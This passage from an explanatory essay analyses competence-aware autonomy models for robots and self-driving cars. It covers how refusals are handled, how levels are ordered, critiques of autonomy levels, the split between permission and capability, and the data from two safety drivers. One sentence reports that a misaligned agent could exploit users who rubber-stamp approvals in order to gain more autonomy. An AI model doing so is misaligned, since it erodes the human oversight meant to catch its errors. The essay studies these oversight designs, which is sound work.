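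The car could learn from the repeated refusals, but it might take a long time. Asking until the driver approves has a lower expected cost than manual control as long as the estimated probability of refusal is below 8/13, or about 0.62. Suppose the car estimates this probability as (refusals + 1) / (requests + 2). If it has recorded 10 approvals and 10 refusals, it will stop asking after 7 more refusals in a row. If it has recorded 100 of each, it will take 61, so a car with more experience will keep asking for longer when the driver is never going to agree.

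The cost of the maneuver can change the planner's choice. If each attempt costs c, even when the driver refuses it, the three totals become 2c + 7, 1.5c + 8.5 and c + 10. All three equal 13 when c is 3, and their order reverses when c is larger. Maneuvers at Amherst intersections cost 10, so asking until the driver approves would cost 27 and handing over immediately would cost 20. The model's definition adds the maneuver's cost for every attempt, so the car would hand over there because a refused turn costs as much as a completed one. That assumption is hard to justify.

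The planner also can't apply the Amherst rule that the car must choose a different action after a refusal, because the state doesn't record refusals.

Storing the last level helps only partly. Suppose the car drives unsupervised between intersections. If its last level at an intersection is "verified", the driver has probably just refused a request there. Since κ can depend on the last level, a designer could forbid another request. But the stored level doesn't show which maneuver the driver refused, so after a refused left turn, the car couldn't ask to turn right either. And if the car waited for one step under supervision, "supervised" would replace "verified" and it could ask to turn left again.

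Recording refusals separately for each of the four maneuvers would solve this but multiply the number of states by 16. The planner could instead maintain a belief about whether the driver's refusals are permanent, much as the drone planner does with fatigue. That would add fewer variables but make the problem partially observable.

### Which levels are neighbors

The levels are discrete, and the designers choose them in advance. For example, a car can't switch to driving alone but more slowly unless that is already one of its levels or actions. Gated exploration also requires a definition of which levels are adjacent, which depends on how the model orders them.

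The 2022 definition compares the expected costs of doing a whole task at a single level. In the earlier door example, the cost is 5 for manual control, about 4.3 for verified operation, 2.9 for supervised and 1.25 for unsupervised. The printed inequality is reversed, so unsupervised operation counts as the lowest level and manual control as the highest. This reversal alone doesn't harm gated exploration, because each level still has the same neighbors.

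The bigger problem is that any ranking of two levels has to hold for every possible task. Suppose a building has a second door, where the operator refuses every request and overrides every attempt. With the earlier costs for the distrustful operator, this door costs 5 under manual control, 6 under supervision and 7 unsupervised. A robot that uses only verified operation never gets through.

Manual control now has a lower cost than supervised operation at one door and a higher cost at the other, so the definition doesn't rank either above the other. The same is true of manual control and each remaining level. Two levels can't be neighbors if neither ranks above the other, so a robot that starts with only manual control could never request another level. Supervised and unsupervised operation are also unranked relative to each other, but each has a lower cost than verified operation at both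 doors, so each is a neighbor of verified operation. A robot that may ask for approval could therefore request unsupervised operation immediately, without ever having acted under supervision.

Exploring this way would be undesirable, so a designer would have to use the informal order instead, from manual control to unsupervised operation. Basich and colleagues also list the four levels in that order. The order matters because the convergence theorem requires a path of neighboring levels.

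### The case against levels

Some specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, think designers should stop using levels of autonomy. In 2012 a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, recommended that the department abandon them. It argued that levels draw attention to the computer and away from its collaboration with the operator. It also objected to the idea that a vehicle could be designed to work at one level for an entire mission.

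Matthew Johnson's alternative, coactive design, develops abilities that support the ways people and robots depend on each other, as Goodrich, Adams and Scheutz explain in *Autonomy Reconsidered*. At a stiff door, for instance, a person might hold the latch while the robot pushes, or the robot might report that something is blocking the door. The four levels of a competence-aware system don't describe this kind of joint work. The person can approve, refuse or take over, but can't, for example, tell the robot to push lower down.

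The model chooses a level for each action, so the objection about entire missions doesn't apply to it. It accounts for the person as well as the machine, by putting a cost on the person's involvement and learning from their responses. But it still treats collaboration as a choice from a short list. Mirsky and colleagues want agents to decide when to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or transfer control, while allowing for delayed replies and actions already underway. A competence-aware system can represent some of these choices, but it cannot interrupt a person or refuse an instruction.

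Goodrich and colleagues partly defend levels. They point out that Sheridan's scale describes a relationship between a person and a machine by specifying who is responsible for starting, stopping or intervening in a behavior. The scale assumes that the machine is capable. On this reading, a high level is not a sign that the machine is intelligent, but the scale is still useful.

They also propose a separate measure of capability, called fulfillment. To calculate it, they take every course of events that the robot's program could produce within a time limit and find the share that reaches the goal without help. A thermostat that only has to keep a room cool can have a fulfillment of 1, although it can do very little else.

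Fulfillment doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the robot. When a distrustful operator replaces a trusting one, the robot's competence at the door falls from unsupervised operation to manual control, but its fulfillment stays the same. Comparing competence with fulfillment would help a designer tell whether a problem lies in the robot itself or in its relationship with the operator.

Fulfillment still depends on how the designer set up the robot's goals. Goodrich and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that has to cross a 17-by-17 grid. In the low-fulfillment version, the robot moves in the intended direction only 40% of the time, and it often stays near the start to avoid hitting walls. The penalty for hitting a wall is 1. The reward for reaching the goal is 2, but the goal is at least 32 steps away, so a discount factor of 0.9 per step reduces the reward's value at the start to about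 0.07. The robot therefore stays near the start partly because of the discount factor, not just because it steers poorly. The high-fulfillment version has different steering, a different discount factor and a different time limit, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

### Permission and capability

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) make a similar distinction in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability, and define five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer.

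To show that the two can vary separately, they describe one agent doing the same research task at every level with the same model and tools. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search terms. At the highest level, the agent writes the entire report, and the user can only watch or switch the agent off.

A competence-aware system already partly separates what the robot can do, described by T, from what it may do, described by κ. The planner then chooses among the permitted levels by cost. Feng and colleagues leave the choice of level to the developer, who would have to weigh the costs of each level without such a calculation.

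Their scale also shows that levels are hard to compare across systems. Their approver role is the second-highest level of autonomy, whereas asking for approval is the second-lowest level in a competence-aware system. The person has to answer more often in a competence-aware system, because a robot at the verified level asks before it acts, while an agent with an approver asks only when it gets stuck or is about to do something consequential.

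Feng and colleagues suggest measuring autonomy by first running an agent without a user. If it reaches a set success rate, it is at the highest level. If not, the testers gradually increase the user's involvement until it does. But an agent may fail alone either because it lacks the skill or because its developers made it wait for an approval that nobody gives, so the test doesn't separate the agent's skill from its developers' design choices, as Feng and colleagues want to do.

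Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, apply the distinction in a review procedure for ExxonMobil, where they work. Reviewers first rate an agent's capability on a five-level scale, and this rating sets an upper limit on its permitted autonomy. They then consider the risk, whether people can reverse the agent's actions, and who is accountable. At the lowest permitted level, the agent acts only when a person calls on it. If even that is too risky, the company should redesign the application before deploying it.

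Reversibility matters a great deal in this procedure. People can supervise an agent fairly loosely when it saves code to a version-control system, because they can undo its changes, but they can't undo commands to a chemical plant in the same way. A competence-aware system has no separate test for reversibility, so its designers have to express it through costs or through κ.

Zheng and colleagues also recommend keeping the number of levels small for a practical reason, because engineers, lawyers and risk managers all have to reach consistent decisions when they apply the scale. The company found that five levels worked well but accepts that other organizations may need a different number. A short list also helps a planner, since each extra level enlarges the problem.

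Part of the disagreement over levels is about words. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) also has two scales, but it uses "autonomy" for the capability and "degree of supervision" for the other. An outsider may not be able to check either one. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) notes that observers can't measure a system's level in operation, although designers can specify it during development.

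### A consistent person who takes over at once

Basich and colleagues describe the person by the features the person considers, a fixed probability for each response, and a fixed set of levels the person might allow. They also assume that the person is consistent, meaning that each state and action has one correct response, which the person gives with at least a certain probability.

A consistent person may still have poor judgement. Feng and colleagues list rubber-stamping as an open problem for agents whose users act as approvers. Users who lose interest approve actions with less care, and a misaligned agent could exploit this to gain more autonomy.

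In a competence-aware system, an operator who approves everything without looking counts as perfectly consistent. The robot would soon predict this operator's responses correctly and could get permission to act alone everywhere. It could then meet the definitions of level-safe and level-optimal even if it kept breaking doors. Only the separate assumption that the person understands the robot's limits rules this out.

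To make that assumption more realistic, Basich and colleagues suggest a training period in which the person watches the robot work, and standard criteria for when to approve or override. Both would probably help, but a driver who follows set criteria might ignore a hazard the criteria don't cover, such as the black ice in the earlier example.

The model also assumes that control passes to the person instantly. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that a handover can be long and complicated, but they leave that process out to keep the model clear. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 67 meters during a five-second handover. The car at the blocked lane, which decides about once a second, would make about five decisions in that time.

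A handover that can fail would also undermine the guarantee that some plan reaches the goal. If one handover in ten fails, as in the motorway example, no plan that needs a handover is certain to succeed. Tiredness makes failure more likely, just as it reduced the operator's performance in the drone example. Mirsky and colleagues add that passing a problem to a person who lacks the context, time or expertise to deal with it achieves little.

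### Two safety drivers

Finally, the models assume that there is only one person. Basich and colleagues have some evidence on this assumption from a prototype self-driving car with two safety drivers. The car either drove under supervision or left the driving to the human. A driver overrode the car by braking or accelerating while it was in control.

For each driver, they calculated how strongly 11 features of the car's model correlated with three override signals. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none. These are the results for four of the features, which the paper numbers but doesn't name:

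| Feature | Driver 1: signals 1, 2 and 3 | Driver 2: signals 1, 2 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.171, −0.146, −0.055 | 0.222, 0.255, −0.410 |
| 3 | −0.399, 0.267, 0.220 | −0.212, −0.197, 0.361 |
| 5 | −0.379, 0.257, 0.205 | −0.372, 0.311, 0.208 |
| 11 | 0.175, −0.059, −0.168 | 0.325, 0.295, −0.549 |

The results for feature 5 are similar for both drivers. For feature 3, the correlation with the second signal is positive for one driver and negative for the other. Basich and colleagues conclude that no single feedback model suits everyone. This is plausible, but they call the analysis preliminary and don't say how many overrides it includes, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

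They also state that no correlation is larger than 0.4 in size, but the table in their preprint lists −0.549 and −0.410 for the second driver. The error matters little, since even a correlation of −0.549 accounts for only about 30% of the variation in that signal.

These weak correlations don't establish Basich and colleagues' conclusion that the model lacks features that matter to the drivers, because features that predict the overrides well together can each correlate weakly with them. For example, the simulated Amherst driver objects to a right turn only when three conditions hold at once. Together, the conditions predict the driver's objections perfectly, but if each holds half the time, independently of the others, its own correlation with the objections is only 0.38. The safety drivers may likewise have been responding to combinations of features that the car already had. Testing how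 well all 11 features together predict the overrides would be more informative.

If the drivers differ, a car that pools their responses will choose the wrong level of autonomy for both. Suppose one driver always overrides a certain turn, the other never does, and they drive equally often. The pooled probability of an override is 0.5. At the Amherst costs, the expected cost to the human is then 6 for supervised operation and 10 for manual control, so the car attempts the turn under supervision with both drivers. This costs the first driver 11, instead of 10 under manual control, and the second driver 1, instead of 0 under unsupervised operation. These losses are small, but the second driver has to keep watching a turn that the car could make alone, because 0.5 is far above the Amherst limit of 0.15 for unsupervised operation.

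Adding the driver's identity to the state would fix this, but it would double the number of states, and the car would have to learn about each driver from half the data.
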